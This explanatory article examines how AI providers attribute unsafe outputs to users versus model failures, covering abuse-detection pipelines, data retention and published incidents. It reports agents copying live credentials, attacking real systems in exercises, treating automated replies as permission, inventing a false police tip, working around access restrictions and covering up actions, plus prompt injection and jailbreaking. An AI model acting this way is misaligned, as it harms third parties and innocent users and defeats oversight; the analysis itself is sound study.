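# Telling user abuse from model failure when an AI system produces something unsafe

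## What does it mean to blame a user for what a model did?

Companies that run large AI models forbid uses such as scams and attacks on other people's computers, and they scan what users write and what the models produce for breaches. An *unsafe output* is text, an image or an action by a model that breaks the provider's rules, whoever caused it. When a scan finds one, the provider can warn the account holder, restrict or close the account, or report the matter to the authorities. These measures make sense if the user wanted the unsafe output, but models can also produce unsafe outputs in response to innocent requests, and they sometimes follow instructions that an outsider has hidden in a web page or a file. *Misattribution* means assigning an unsafe output to the wrong cause, and it hurts users most when a provider blames them for something the model did. Few providers publish how they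 tell the causes apart, so outsiders have to rely on company statements, research on test systems and complaints from people who lost their accounts.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to move a website to a new server. An *agent* is a model that acts through tools, such as by running commands, opening files or filling in web forms, and chooses each step based on the results of the last. This agent copies the site's files and finds the address of a second machine in an old configuration file. The machine may once have hosted the site's database, but it now belongs to somebody else. The agent runs a port scan on it, trying its network entry points one after another to see which are open. Break-ins often start with a port scan, so a *classifier*, a model that sorts text into categories such as "harmless" and "cyber abuse", puts a *flag* on the conversation to mark it as a possible violation.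 The flag counts against the user's account, although the user never typed the address and may not know that the scan took place.

The case is partly real. In *False Positive Account Deactivation*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user says that the company deactivated an organization account after Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, generated shell commands for a migration on the user's own infrastructure. The post gives one side only, and the user is guessing that those commands were the trigger. The probe of a stranger's machine is an illustration and does not come from the post. But agents do overstep in comparable ways. In *SNARE* (2026), Qu, Liu and colleagues asked four coding agents to migrate an old database to a new layout. All four opened a file containing the live system's passwords and copied them into files of their own. The prompt had given no permission to touch live credentials,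 but it had told the agents to reuse the existing configuration, so the limit they overstepped was not clear-cut. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists a less ambiguous case, in which the company's model Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.

### How a response comes about

A language model takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. In the migration, the user's sentence is a small part of that text. It comes after standing instructions from the *operator*, the business or developer that builds a product on the provider's model. A hosting company might, for instance, tell its agent to check every linked machine before a move. The text can also include notes from earlier sessions and documents the system has fetched for this one. Each time the agent uses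 a tool, the system adds the result to the text, so after forty commands most of the text may have come from files and other programs.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of agents that update their own memory and tools, write this down compactly. They treat an agent as a bundle *A* = (Θ, *M*, *T*, *W*) of model parameters Θ, memory *M*, tools *T* and workflow rules *W*. What the agent does is a trace τ, a record of steps, drawn from a probability distribution. In slightly simplified notation:

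τ ~ π( · | *A*, *g*, *o*)

Here *g* is the goal and *o* is what the agent observes in messages, files and web pages. The user of the migration agent supplied *g* and some of the files in *o*. The provider trained the parameters, and the operator probably chose the tools and the workflow. If the scan comes from the parameters, tools or workflow, investigators will not find its source by searching the user's messages.

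The sign ~ stands for a random draw. The software usually picks each next word by chance, weighted by the model's probabilities, so the same input can lead to different actions. This is called *sampling*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) shows how much the results can vary. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organizations. That rate comes from a test of attack skills and can't be applied to website migrations. But suppose a migration agent scanned a stranger's machine once in fifty jobs. If fifty users typed the same sentence, about one of them would be flagged, despite having done nothing the others had not.

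### One log entry, several histories

The key entry in the provider's log is a port scan of a certain address, and it would look the same in several different cases. The user may have wanted the scan and disguised the request as a migration. The agent may have overreached on its own, or followed the operator's instruction to check linked machines. Or someone may have planted a line in the old site's files telling any agent that read it to scan that address, which is called *prompt injection*.

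Commands can hide much more. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", which programmers use to delete compiled files and rebuild a program. What it deletes depends on a separate file, the Makefile. In one of the paper's two workspaces, the command removes only the compiled files, and in the other it removes the source code and the project's whole history. A checker that reads only the command can't distinguish the two cases. The paper also describes the classifier behind Claude Code Auto Mode, a setting in which Anthropic's coding agent can run commands without asking the user about each one. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' outputs. Although it decides whether a command may run rather than judging an account, a reviewer with the same view of the migration would see a request and then a scan,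 but not the configuration file that connects them.

A log can seem to show a user's consent when no user was present. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) describes simulated hacking exercises in which an OpenAI model worked with no human present. Whenever the model asked for permission, the software replied in the user's place with "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement". Someone who read only the exchange could mistake that reply for a user's approval of an attack. GPT-6 Astra asked about a specific action at least once in 82% of runs, and in 44% it treated the stock reply as permission, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automated. These figures overstate what ordinary use would show, because they come from the ten scenarios that had provoked the most out-of-scope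 behavior in early testing, and OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off.

Reading the log more carefully does not always help. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) proves that an agent with a poisoned memory and a badly trained model with a clean memory can leave identical session logs.

### Four causes and a separate error

The scan in the migration has four possible explanations. The simplest is that the user sought it, in which case the provider's rules against misuse apply as written.

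A *model failure* is an unsafe output that the user neither asked for nor tried to bring about. For coding agents, *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition that a program can check. Let *A* be the set of actions that the prompt authorizes, explicitly or implicitly. An action is overeager if it lies outside *A* and either changes the state of the system or reads something from a list of sensitive places. Most disputes will be about what the prompt implicitly authorizes. A user who asks for a migration has surely authorized the agent to read the old configuration file. Reasonable engineers could disagree about whether the user has also authorized it to look at the machines named in that file, and an abuse reviewer would have to decide.

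Text from a third party can also cause the scan, as with the planted line in the old site's files. Several causes can also combine, in which case blame belongs in several places. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security exercises. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company, but a real company had the same name, a misconfiguration had left the exercise connected to the internet, and the prompt did not say which systems were in scope. The model recognized that the company was real, assumed it was a permitted target, and attacked it.

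Anthropic also changed its mind about these cases. On July 30 it described three of them as closer to operational failures because Claude kept referring to the internet as a simulation. After rerunning parts of the transcripts and examining the models' internal activity, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had read the evidence in a biased way. It also conceded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. Its first attribution needed correcting even though it had the full transcripts, the models themselves and more than a month, and a pipeline that sorts flags in bulk can hardly give each one that much attention.

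Misattribution differs from a *false alarm*, in which the content was harmless and should not have been flagged. In misattribution, something unsafe did happen, but the provider blames the wrong party. The table compares the true cause with the cause the provider assigns.

| What really happened | Provider blames the user | Provider blames the model | Provider blames third-party text |
|---|---|---|---|
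| The user sought it | Correct | A malicious user keeps the account and can try again; engineers look for a fault in the wrong place | A malicious user keeps the account; engineers hunt for a planted text that does not exist |
| The model failed on an innocent request | An innocent user loses access; the fault remains and reaches other users | Correct | The fault remains; the provider blocks a harmless source |
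| Third-party text caused it | An innocent user loses access; the text remains for the next agent that reads it | Retraining leaves the text in place | Correct |
| Several causes combined | The user carries all the blame; the other causes remain | A user or outsider who helped bring it about goes unnoticed | The model's weakness, or the user's part, remains |
| Nothing unsafe (false alarm) | A user loses access over harmless work | Developers teach the model to refuse harmless work | The provider blocks a harmless source |

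The top row is why providers cannot give every user the benefit of the doubt. If providers always accepted the excuse that "the agent did it on its own," attackers would learn to word their requests so that the harmful step seemed to originate with the agent.

Some tools can trace a failure only to the user. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) presents a method for finding the passages in a long conversation that led a model to misbehave. The method searches only the user's turns and uses the assistant's turns as context. This design is sensible given the paper's definition of failure, which covers only cases where the model complied with or advanced an unsafe aim of the user. Applied to the migration, the method would have to mark some words in the request to move a website.

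The November 2026 dispute over reverse engineering, which means taking apart a finished program or device to learn how it works, looks like a run of false alarms. VPNLab's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering*, which draws on reporting by 404 Media, describes Codex users who received warnings or lost their accounts for "cyber abuse", including one who had been studying Samsung televisions. An OpenAI engineer called the blocks "mostly accidental" and said that Codex users may do such work. KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* (2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic officially forbids reverse engineering, but that their classifiers react to the analysis of compiled programs. Another forum post, *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive*, is a first-hand report of losing a ChatGPT account in June 2026 after using Codex to scan the team's own app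 for weaknesses. If the report is accurate, the user did ask for the scans, and the mistake was to treat them as abuse.

False alarms and misattributions need different fixes. A perfect detector of unsafe content would eliminate false alarms but wouldn't correct any misattributions. In the migration, the agent really did scan a stranger's machine, so the detector would be right to flag the scan, but the user could still be wrongly blamed for it.

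### Cause, intent and responsibility

OpenAI tells users on a help page that "Account bans occur when there are violations of our Usage Policies" or its terms of service. Banning the owner of the migrated website would therefore decide at once what caused the scan, what the user meant, and who should answer for it, even though the answer to one of these questions doesn't determine the others.

A user's words can cause harm that the user did not intend. Wu and colleagues ran their tests on 682 tasks, each starting from a developer's legitimate request. In 233 of them, the developer explicitly asks for something that the state of the workspace shows to be dangerous. A similar case in a server migration would be an order to wipe the old server while the only backup is still on it. An agent that obeyed would be doing what the user said, and the order would cause the loss, but the user wanted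 a clean handover.

The cause of an output is also not always the party that has to answer for it. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) recounts how Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide that said "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". The model had seen nobody. It directly caused the false tip, but it cannot apologize to the police department or pay for the time it wasted. The incidents Anthropic disclosed came from its own testing and internal use, and it notified the agencies involved.

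People may also have to answer for things they never meant to happen. *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services He Never Asked For* (Smith, 2026) describes how Christian Posta, an executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a problem on his computer. The agent fixed it, but also signed him up for services he had not asked for at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Any bill would presumably go to him first. The user in the migration could be in the same position. The owner of the scanned machine sees a scan coming from the user's server and can fairly ask the user for an explanation, even if the user has broken no rule against misuse.

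## What do deployed systems look at before they act against an account?

Providers find and act on forbidden use through an *abuse detection pipeline*, a sequence of classifiers, account scores, human review and sanctions. Most of what outsiders know about these pipelines comes from documents for business customers, who usually reach a model through an *API*, an interface that lets their own software send it requests. These customers want to know who can read their data, so providers explain storage and access in some detail.

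### Classifiers on both sides of the exchange

The fullest description comes from Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure. Microsoft monitors for abuse to find customers whose use might break its terms. Classifiers check prompts and the model's responses for set categories of harm and give each finding a severity level. Microsoft also runs a content filter, which classifies the same text and can stop a response immediately.

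AWS offers models from several companies through Amazon Bedrock. The April 2026 version of its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described classifiers that checked inputs and outputs and labeled each finding with a type of harm and a confidence level. According to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude and runs several at once, each for a different kind of harm. For cybersecurity and biology, OpenAI runs an extra check when either the request or the response looks risky. To detect child sexual exploitation, it combines checks on prompts with classifiers that consider context.

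None of these companies describes a label for who introduced the unsafe content. In an ordinary chat, whether a classifier flags the prompt or the response is a fair guide, because the user typed the prompt and the model wrote the response. It is a poor guide for an agent, because the input doesn't come only from the user. In the website migration, the operator's instruction, the old configuration file and any planted line would all count as input, just like the user's request.

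A model's output can also become part of its later input. Software that runs an agent often resends the whole history with each new request, so a command the model wrote at step ten is part of the input at step eleven. A classifier could flag the same port scan twice, first as a response and then as a prompt. The providers don't say whether their systems recognize such repeats.

When a classifier flags that a user may want spam or malware, Anthropic sometimes adds its own text to the model's standing instructions, called the *system prompt*. The model's output then depends partly on text that neither the user nor the operator chose.

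Uploaded images are easier to trace. Anthropic compares their hashes, short codes computed from each file, with databases of known child sexual abuse material. A match shows that someone using the account uploaded the image, though that person may not be the account's owner.

### Samples and summaries

Some misuse becomes visible only across several messages. In *best-of-N jailbreaking*, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets past the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* cites this attack as one reason the company keeps traffic from its most capable models and analyzes many requests together. An OpenAI employee quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted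 cyberattack.

Nobody can read all that traffic, so providers review samples, summaries or usage patterns instead. When Microsoft detects signs of abuse, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and completions, which an AI model reviews by default. Anthropic uses *hierarchical summarization* to watch for harmful hacking and misuse of its computer-control tools. It summarizes each interaction, then searches the summaries for concerns about the account. For its Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) model, Google Cloud turns the logs into anonymized "shingles" and studies usage patterns. In text analysis, shingles are short overlapping runs of words.

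All three methods can lose the evidence that would clear a user. A sample may contain the port scan but not the earlier step in which the agent opened the configuration file. A summary could accurately state that "the user's agent moved a website and scanned an outside machine" but leave out who chose the target. Anthropic does not say whether its summaries distinguish the user's instructions from the model's decisions. If they don't, the company could easily ask for that distinction in the prompt that produces them.

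### How a flag on a response becomes a fact about the account

Microsoft calls its scoring stage "Abuse Pattern Capture". The score depends on how often the classifiers found harmful content in a customer's prompts and completions, how severe it was, and how intentional the behavior appears. The direction and urgency of the pattern matter too. Microsoft does not publish a formula, but a simple sum is enough to show what happens to the question of cause:

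S(c) = Σᵢ [ w(pᵢ) + w(rᵢ) ]

Here *c* is a customer, *pᵢ* is the customer's *i*-th prompt, *rᵢ* is the model's response to it, and *w* is the severity that a classifier assigns, with 0 for harmless text. Suppose a port scan of a stranger's machine has severity 3. One customer asks for three website migrations, and the model adds such a scan to each. Each prompt scores 0 and each response scores 3, for a total of 9. Another customer asks for three scans of strangers' machines, and the model refuses each time. Each prompt scores 3 and each response scores 0, so the total is also 9.

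Once a finding about a response is added to a customer's total, the total alone does not show whether the finding came from a prompt or a response. A pipeline could keep separate totals for the two, or store each finding's label and look it up later. Microsoft may well do one of these, but it does not say whether it does.

Microsoft's system takes intent into account, which might let it tell the two customers apart. Microsoft's example is a customer who repeatedly attempts *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to get a model past its safeguards. Such prompts are evidence about the person who wrote them. Repetition alone is weaker evidence, because it can result from the operator's instructions. If the operator has told the agent to check every linked machine, the agent may scan one in every migration. Microsoft gives no figures for how well its system judges intent from text.

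According to OpenAI's help page on the GPT-5.6 models, a high recent volume of potentially risky requests about cybersecurity or biology can lead to extra checks on every request from an account, whatever the subject. OpenAI planned to apply this across ChatGPT and Codex together, so a coding agent's work could slow down an unrelated chat. The company tells users that a notice does not by itself mean it has found a violation. A response can also trigger a single check, but OpenAI describes the volume in terms of "requests" and does not say whether a risky response to a harmless request counts toward it.

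OpenAI sorts API requests to GPT-5 by risk. If an organization's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI emails a warning, and if they continue past a stated period, usually seven days, it cuts off the organization's access to the model. Anthropic ties its API warnings to thresholds of violating behavior "across their entire API account". It also tells users that it warns them when it believes "their prompts" break its rules. That wording suits a person who typed something forbidden better than an account that reached the threshold because of what a model did, which can happen on a busy account as even rare model failures accumulate.

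### What is left for a human reviewer

A person who looked at the whole migration could find the configuration file and see where the address came from, but that depends on what the provider stored. For most of Google's own models, Google Cloud may log prompts, but not responses, when its classifiers find suspicious activity. A reviewer would see the request to move the website and, if the agent's software had sent the history again, most of the earlier steps, but not the model's last action.

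Google's *Additional usage policies*, which cover developers who use the Gemini models through a separate API, provide for a fuller record of prompts, context and outputs. They describe the context as whatever "you provide with your prompts", without distinguishing a developer's own words from a file that an agent fetched. Reviewers may confirm or correct the automated classification, following guidelines that Google has not made public. Microsoft's reviewers do much the same, but only when its automated review is unavailable or its confidence is too low.

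The table compares the default arrangements. Customers with special agreements can often avoid storage or human review.

| Service | What the provider scans | What it keeps, and for how long | Whether a person may read it | Where the record attaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS: Amazon Bedrock | Inputs and outputs | Flagged traffic for most OpenAI models, all traffic for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1; up to 30 days | AWS staff may read flagged Fable traffic | The AWS account |
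| Microsoft: hosted OpenAI models | Prompts and completions | Material for human review; no period given | Employees, if automated review falls short | The customer's Azure resource or subscription |
| Google: Gemini API | API use, including prompts and outputs | Prompts, context and outputs; 55 days | Employees may assess flagged content | The developer's project |
| Google Cloud: most Google models | Customer activity | Prompts, after suspicious activity; up to 90 days | Employees may assess flagged prompts | The cloud customer |
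| Google Cloud: advanced Anthropic and OpenAI models | Prompts and responses | All prompts and responses; up to 30 days | Employees may assess flagged prompts | The cloud customer |
| OpenAI: API | Requests and responses | Prompts, responses and classifier results; normally up to 30 days | Staff may review flagged content | The organization, or one end user if the operator sends identifiers |
| Anthropic: API, Mythos-class models | Prompts and outputs | Both; 30 days, longer in rare cases after a flag | A small group of approved reviewers, for example after a flag | The API account |

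These arrangements change quickly. In April 2026 AWS told Bedrock customers that it did not store their inputs or outputs and that no human reviewed them. When AWS launched Claude Fable 5 in June, it said that Anthropic required human review and 30 days of storage, and customers had to let AWS share their data with Anthropic. By late 2026 AWS no longer shared the data with Anthropic, and only AWS staff could review it. A customer contesting a flag has to find out which terms applied at the time.

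Microsoft's storage period is less clear. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, posted on Microsoft's forum in February 2025, a customer named Simon (2025) pointed out that the company had removed a sentence about storing all prompts and generated content for up to thirty days. In its October 2025 revision, Microsoft still described the store that human reviewers use but gave no storage period. It also says it does not store prompts and completions that go through only automated review. If an AI model misjudges the migration and no person reviews the exchange, Microsoft may have no copy of it.

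For customers with confidential data, providers have built systems in which their own staff see almost nothing. Until 2026 the usual solution was *zero data retention*, under which the provider discards prompts and responses after processing them. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic was requiring storage for its strongest models, while OpenAI was testing a way to avoid doing so. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that automated systems would examine related interactions in storage that the customer controls, or in encrypted storage to which only the customer holds the keys. OpenAI would learn the category and severity of an alert but could not read the conversation. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* set out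 a plan under which flags go straight to the customer, whose staff confirm real misuse and clear false positives.

Under both systems, the customer holds the evidence about cause. This helps because a hosting company knows whether it told its agent to check linked machines, while a provider's reviewer might have to guess. But the hosting company also has a reason to blame the model or one of its own users. If OpenAI acts on an alert, it has only a category and a severity to go on unless the customer shares more, and it can't determine from those whether the user, the operator or the model chose the scan.

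### Whom the sanction reaches

The account holder a provider penalizes is often not the person who wrote the prompt. AWS emails questions about a possible violation to the address on the AWS account and may suspend access if nobody answers. It holds customers responsible for what they and their end users put into Bedrock and for the content that comes out, so it knows whom to contact without determining what caused the output. Microsoft also emails the customer, who can typically explain or fix the behavior unless the abuse is severe or recurring. Google's measures for the Gemini API escalate from an email to usage limits, temporary suspension, and closure, which can extend to other Google services.

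OpenAI recommends that operators attach a *safety identifier* to each request so that it can block one user who appears to break the rules and leave the rest of the product running. The identifier is a stable code for one end user that does not reveal the person's name. For suspicious cybersecurity activity, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that human review and warnings will come before the company temporarily cuts off a single identified user. Without identifiers, the whole organization may lose access.

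A user identifier records whose session produced a flag, which is useful when one customer among thousands is running scams. It can't show whether that customer wanted a port scan the model ran. Identifiers also concentrate the harm from a misattribution on one person instead of spreading it over everyone who uses the operator's product, and OpenAI states in its guidance on GPT-5 that it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier".

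Earlier decisions also affect later ones. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, last updated in May 2026, lists "past or repeat violations" among the factors OpenAI considers when choosing a sanction. If OpenAI wrongly blamed the owner of the migrated website once, a second scan by the same faulty agent could lead to a harsher penalty.

The most serious step is a report to outside authorities. In April 2026 AWS said that it blocks, and may report, child sexual abuse material it detects in images customers send in. Its later wording covers "image inputs or outputs", so an image that a model generated can also lead to a report. AWS may store and review the flagged material to determine what it is, and may report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American organization that collects such reports. AWS does not explain what it would tell the center about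 the request that preceded the image.

### The gray zone

Organized groups often avoid producing unsafe content, so a classifier may have nothing to detect. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) says that "a meaningful share of threat activity continues to fall into a gray zone", meaning requests to translate a text, modify code or create a website, which could be innocent or part of an attack depending on the context. OpenAI says it therefore looks for patterns of behavior and does not rely on isolated interactions.

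One OpenAI case concerns Russian-speaking developers of malicious software. The models refused their direct requests, so the group asked for separate pieces of code, none of them harmful on its own, and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI's investigators noticed that several accounts kept working on the same code across conversations. They also found the users posting evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for criminal groups. In another case, the email address on a ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent *phishing* messages, which trick people into giving up passwords.

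The investigators also look at timing. A cluster of Korean-language accounts was active in narrow time windows, and each account seemed to have its own specialty. The activity overlapped with attacks on South Korean diplomatic missions that the security company Trellix had described. OpenAI banned the accounts but said it could not independently confirm who was behind them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a group that posed as a Hong Kong consulting firm but wrote its prompts in the simplified characters typical of mainland China, mostly during mainland business hours. In the same report, OpenAI also reports banning a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and an API customer for running a romance scam. A few of the people involved had given their occupation as "scammer" when they asked the model for tax advice.

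Anthropic compares an account's activity with typical usage to find unusual spikes, checks its own data against outside reports, and watches forums where attackers meet. The company said in its September announcement that some misuse involves credentials stolen from business customers. Plainly malicious requests may therefore come from an innocent customer's account, and reading the messages would not settle whether the credentials were stolen.

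This is better evidence about people than anything a classifier can extract from a single exchange. A VPN or an odd working hour means little, since many honest users have both, but it is hard to find an innocent explanation for an email address that has sent phishing messages. An investigator would probably find no linked accounts or criminal forum activity for the owner of the migrated website, which should count in the owner's favor. That still wouldn't explain why the agent ran the scan, since an agent can exceed its instructions even when its user is a criminal.

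It is also unclear how many people benefit from investigations like these. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, a small number for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Its case studies describe accounts that it banned, so they can't show how often an investigation clears someone. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says whether it ever investigates a routine flag, such as one for a port scan, in this way before acting.

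### A monitor that treats the model as a possible cause

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes another system, which checks whether an agent is interpreting the user's instructions properly when it transfers or opens sensitive data or makes destructive changes. The system reviews the model's reasoning as well as its actions, and it can stop the conversation. OpenAI states that a flag "does not establish that the user violated a policy" or that the agent disobeyed. No other provider document discussed here distinguishes a flag from a finding of fault as clearly.

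The user, who alone knows what the request was supposed to mean, then helps decide what happened. According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, which covers the company's Astra models, the user can open the findings, compare them with what they wanted the agent to do, and in some cases let the work continue. On phones or under zero data retention, the user gets no detailed explanation and can't resume the chat.

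The system does not monitor requests sent through Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's interfaces for developers. It can stop an agent that uses OpenAI's newer Responses interface only if the software preserves the conversation in certain ways. The review runs alongside the agent's work, so a harmful action may be complete before the system reacts.

OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert* lists what each alert contains: identifiers, a time, the model, whether OpenAI registered a block, a short reason, and one of four types. The types are potentially unintended data transfer, data access and destructive activity, plus "other". No field records where the agent's instruction came from, so an alert about a planted instruction would look the same as one about the model's own mistake. An operator would have to match the alert's identifiers with its own records to tell them apart.

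A port scan does not clearly belong to any of the three named types, so the migration could raise a cybersecurity flag, which may count toward a limit on the account, without raising the alert that would point to the agent. If it raised both, OpenAI would have a reason to hesitate before blaming the user. The company does not say whether the people or programs that handle abuse ever see these alerts. It also does not say how it treats a user who reads the findings and lets the agent continue. That user may have wanted the scan all along, or may only have failed to recognize the address.

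## How often do innocent requests end in unsafe outputs?

When a provider finds a port scan in a customer's session, how much it should suspect the customer depends partly on how often agents run scans that the customer never wanted. Few customers are attackers, so if agents did this once in a thousand sessions, most of the customers the provider blamed might be innocent. If the rate were one in a billion, the provider could blame the customer and almost never be wrong. The published figures do not measure this rate directly. Most come from tests designed to provoke failures or from companies watching their own staff at work, and they use different units, such as images, single replies or whole sessions.

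### Images nobody asked for

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), a safety report on the company's image generator, describes an early version that sometimes made suggestive pictures from prompts that had nothing to do with sex. One of these prompts asked for "an individual enjoying a leisurely picnic in the park". The problem was most noticeable in pictures of women.

OpenAI distinguishes such prompts from "visual synonyms", as when someone writes "red liquid" to get a picture of blood. Both kinds of prompt use harmless words, so a classifier that checks only prompts could easily pass both. But unlike someone who asks for a picture of a picnic, the person who writes "red liquid" wants the forbidden picture.

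OpenAI collected harmless prompts that were likely to produce unsafe images. Real examples were hard to find, so it had its language model GPT-4 write more. Classifiers then checked the resulting images. In the version that OpenAI launched, 0.7% of the prompts led to sexual or suggestive images. When a classifier detected such an image, that version ran the prompt again and steered the generator away from whatever had triggered the classifier.

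Ordinary users probably saw a lower rate than 0.7%, since OpenAI chose the prompts to provoke unsafe outputs. But the figure also leaves out any unsafe image that the classifiers missed. Image generators have changed a great deal since 2023, so the figure is now more useful as an example of how to measure the problem than as an estimate of its size.

OpenAI also found that a prompt is a poor guide to the picture it produces. To train its image classifier, it first labeled each training picture as safe or unsafe according to the prompt, assuming the two would match. They often didn't match well enough, because prompts marked as unsafe could still produce safe pictures. OpenAI then corrected the labels with a tool that analyzed the pictures themselves. On one test set, the share of harmless images wrongly flagged fell from 16.9% to 9.6%. Among images from trial users, the share of unsafe ones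 that the classifier caught rose from 83.0% to 89.8%. A provider makes the same assumption in reverse when it infers what a user wanted from what the model produced.

The image generator received text from GPT-4 rather than the user's own prompt. If a request was vague, GPT-4 filled in details, so the words that led to an unwanted picture could have come from GPT-4.

### Agents at work for their own maker

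For agents, the closest thing to a rate from ordinary work is in the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026). The card reports how often the model misbehaved when Anthropic's staff used it, based on an automated search of the records afterward. Only a limited group of outside users had access to the model. The card also includes figures from training and from a simulated test.

| Setting | What Anthropic counted | Out of what | Rate |
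|---|---|---|---|
| Staff use | Attempts to get around a restriction to finish a task | Completions | Below 0.01% |
| Staff use | Starting helper agents with looser permissions than the user probably intended | Completions | Below 0.01% |
| Staff use | Sharing confidential information through web pages that outsiders could open | Completions | Below 0.0002% |
| Staff use, earlier versions | Clear cases of covering up an action | Claude Code transcripts | Below 1 in a million |
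| Training | Attempts to get past network restrictions and download data | Training episodes | About 0.05% |
| Simulated test | Destructive actions while finishing a difficult job | Test runs | 0.3% |

A completion is a single response from the model. An agent produces one at almost every step, so the risk a user faces over a whole job is higher than the rate per completion. Suppose a website migration takes 200 steps and the model tries to get around restrictions in exactly 0.01% of completions. If the risk were equal and independent at each step, about 2% of migrations would include at least one attempt. The real share may be much lower, since Anthropic gives only an upper limit for the rate per completion.

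The risk also varies by task. Anthropic saw most attempts when the model lacked the access it needed or when something was broken. For example, when the model had no login for Slack or GitHub, it sometimes searched for one in the resources it could reach. When a bug blocked most commands, it sometimes used a permitted command that could indirectly run any code. A user with a badly configured server would therefore see more of this behavior than one with a working server, though neither would have asked for it.

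These figures do not translate directly into numbers of flags, because Anthropic's monitoring was designed to detect models overstepping their limits. A classifier for scams or cyberattacks would not flag some of those cases and would flag others outside the monitoring's scope. Anthropic's staff are also unusual users who know the model well. Still, they were doing real work and had no reason to provoke it, so these figures are a better guide to everyday use than most test results.

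Anthropic reports the same upper limit for a later model, Mythos 5.1, with unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Anthropic says the model took these actions to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. Because both figures are upper limits, we can't tell from them whether the newer model behaved better.

The 0.3% in the table comes from a harsher situation, in which the model took over a half-finished job that was hard to complete without side effects, had little time, and could not ask a person for guidance. Another model made up the results of its commands. Mythos Preview did better than every earlier model Anthropic compared it with, yet the company saw more incidents with it in practice. Anthropic attributes this mainly to wider use and, to a lesser extent, to worse behavior in early versions. So a model can fail less often per task and still get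 more innocent users flagged because people give it more to do.

Tests can also miss failures. Before staff could use Mythos Preview as an agent, a team spent 24 hours testing it for dangerous behavior. The most concerning behaviors Anthropic saw emerged only later, in monitored use. Rare failures take many long sessions to find, and the team did not have enough of them.

A very large denominator doesn't solve the problem either. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts that found only the four known break-ins. But the first stage passed on just 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, and a model without internet access can't break into a stranger's system however badly it behaves.

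### The false homicide tip

Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police during a task that had nothing to do with crime. Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. One page about an unsolved homicide had a tip form, which the model filled in with an invented sighting, although the site gave no description of the perpetrator.

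It is arguable whether Anthropic's instructions allowed the model to submit a form at all, but no one could reasonably read a request to try out web pages as permission to invent a sighting. The tip is therefore a model failure, even if a more careful prompt might have prevented it. If a customer had set the same task, the provider's log would have shown a false witness statement in a murder case, sent from that customer's account.

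The model submitted the tip on July 18, 2026. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Published failure rates count only failures that someone noticed, and this one went unreported for more than eleven weeks at a company that studies its models closely. Small businesses that run agents on other people's websites are unlikely to do better.

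In the same report, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and had used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web access. The company describes the real-world impact of the cases as minimal and calls most of them "persistence", meaning that the model found a way around an obstacle when it should have stopped. The tip does not fit that description well, because the model does not appear to have faced an obstacle.

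According to a Korean-language summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), the cases Anthropic described in detail arose during tasks such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms. Anthropic thought that clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of them, and added that people give models ambiguous tasks every day. Few users who ask an agent to move a website, for example, would think to specify which machines it must leave alone.

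### What one added sentence did

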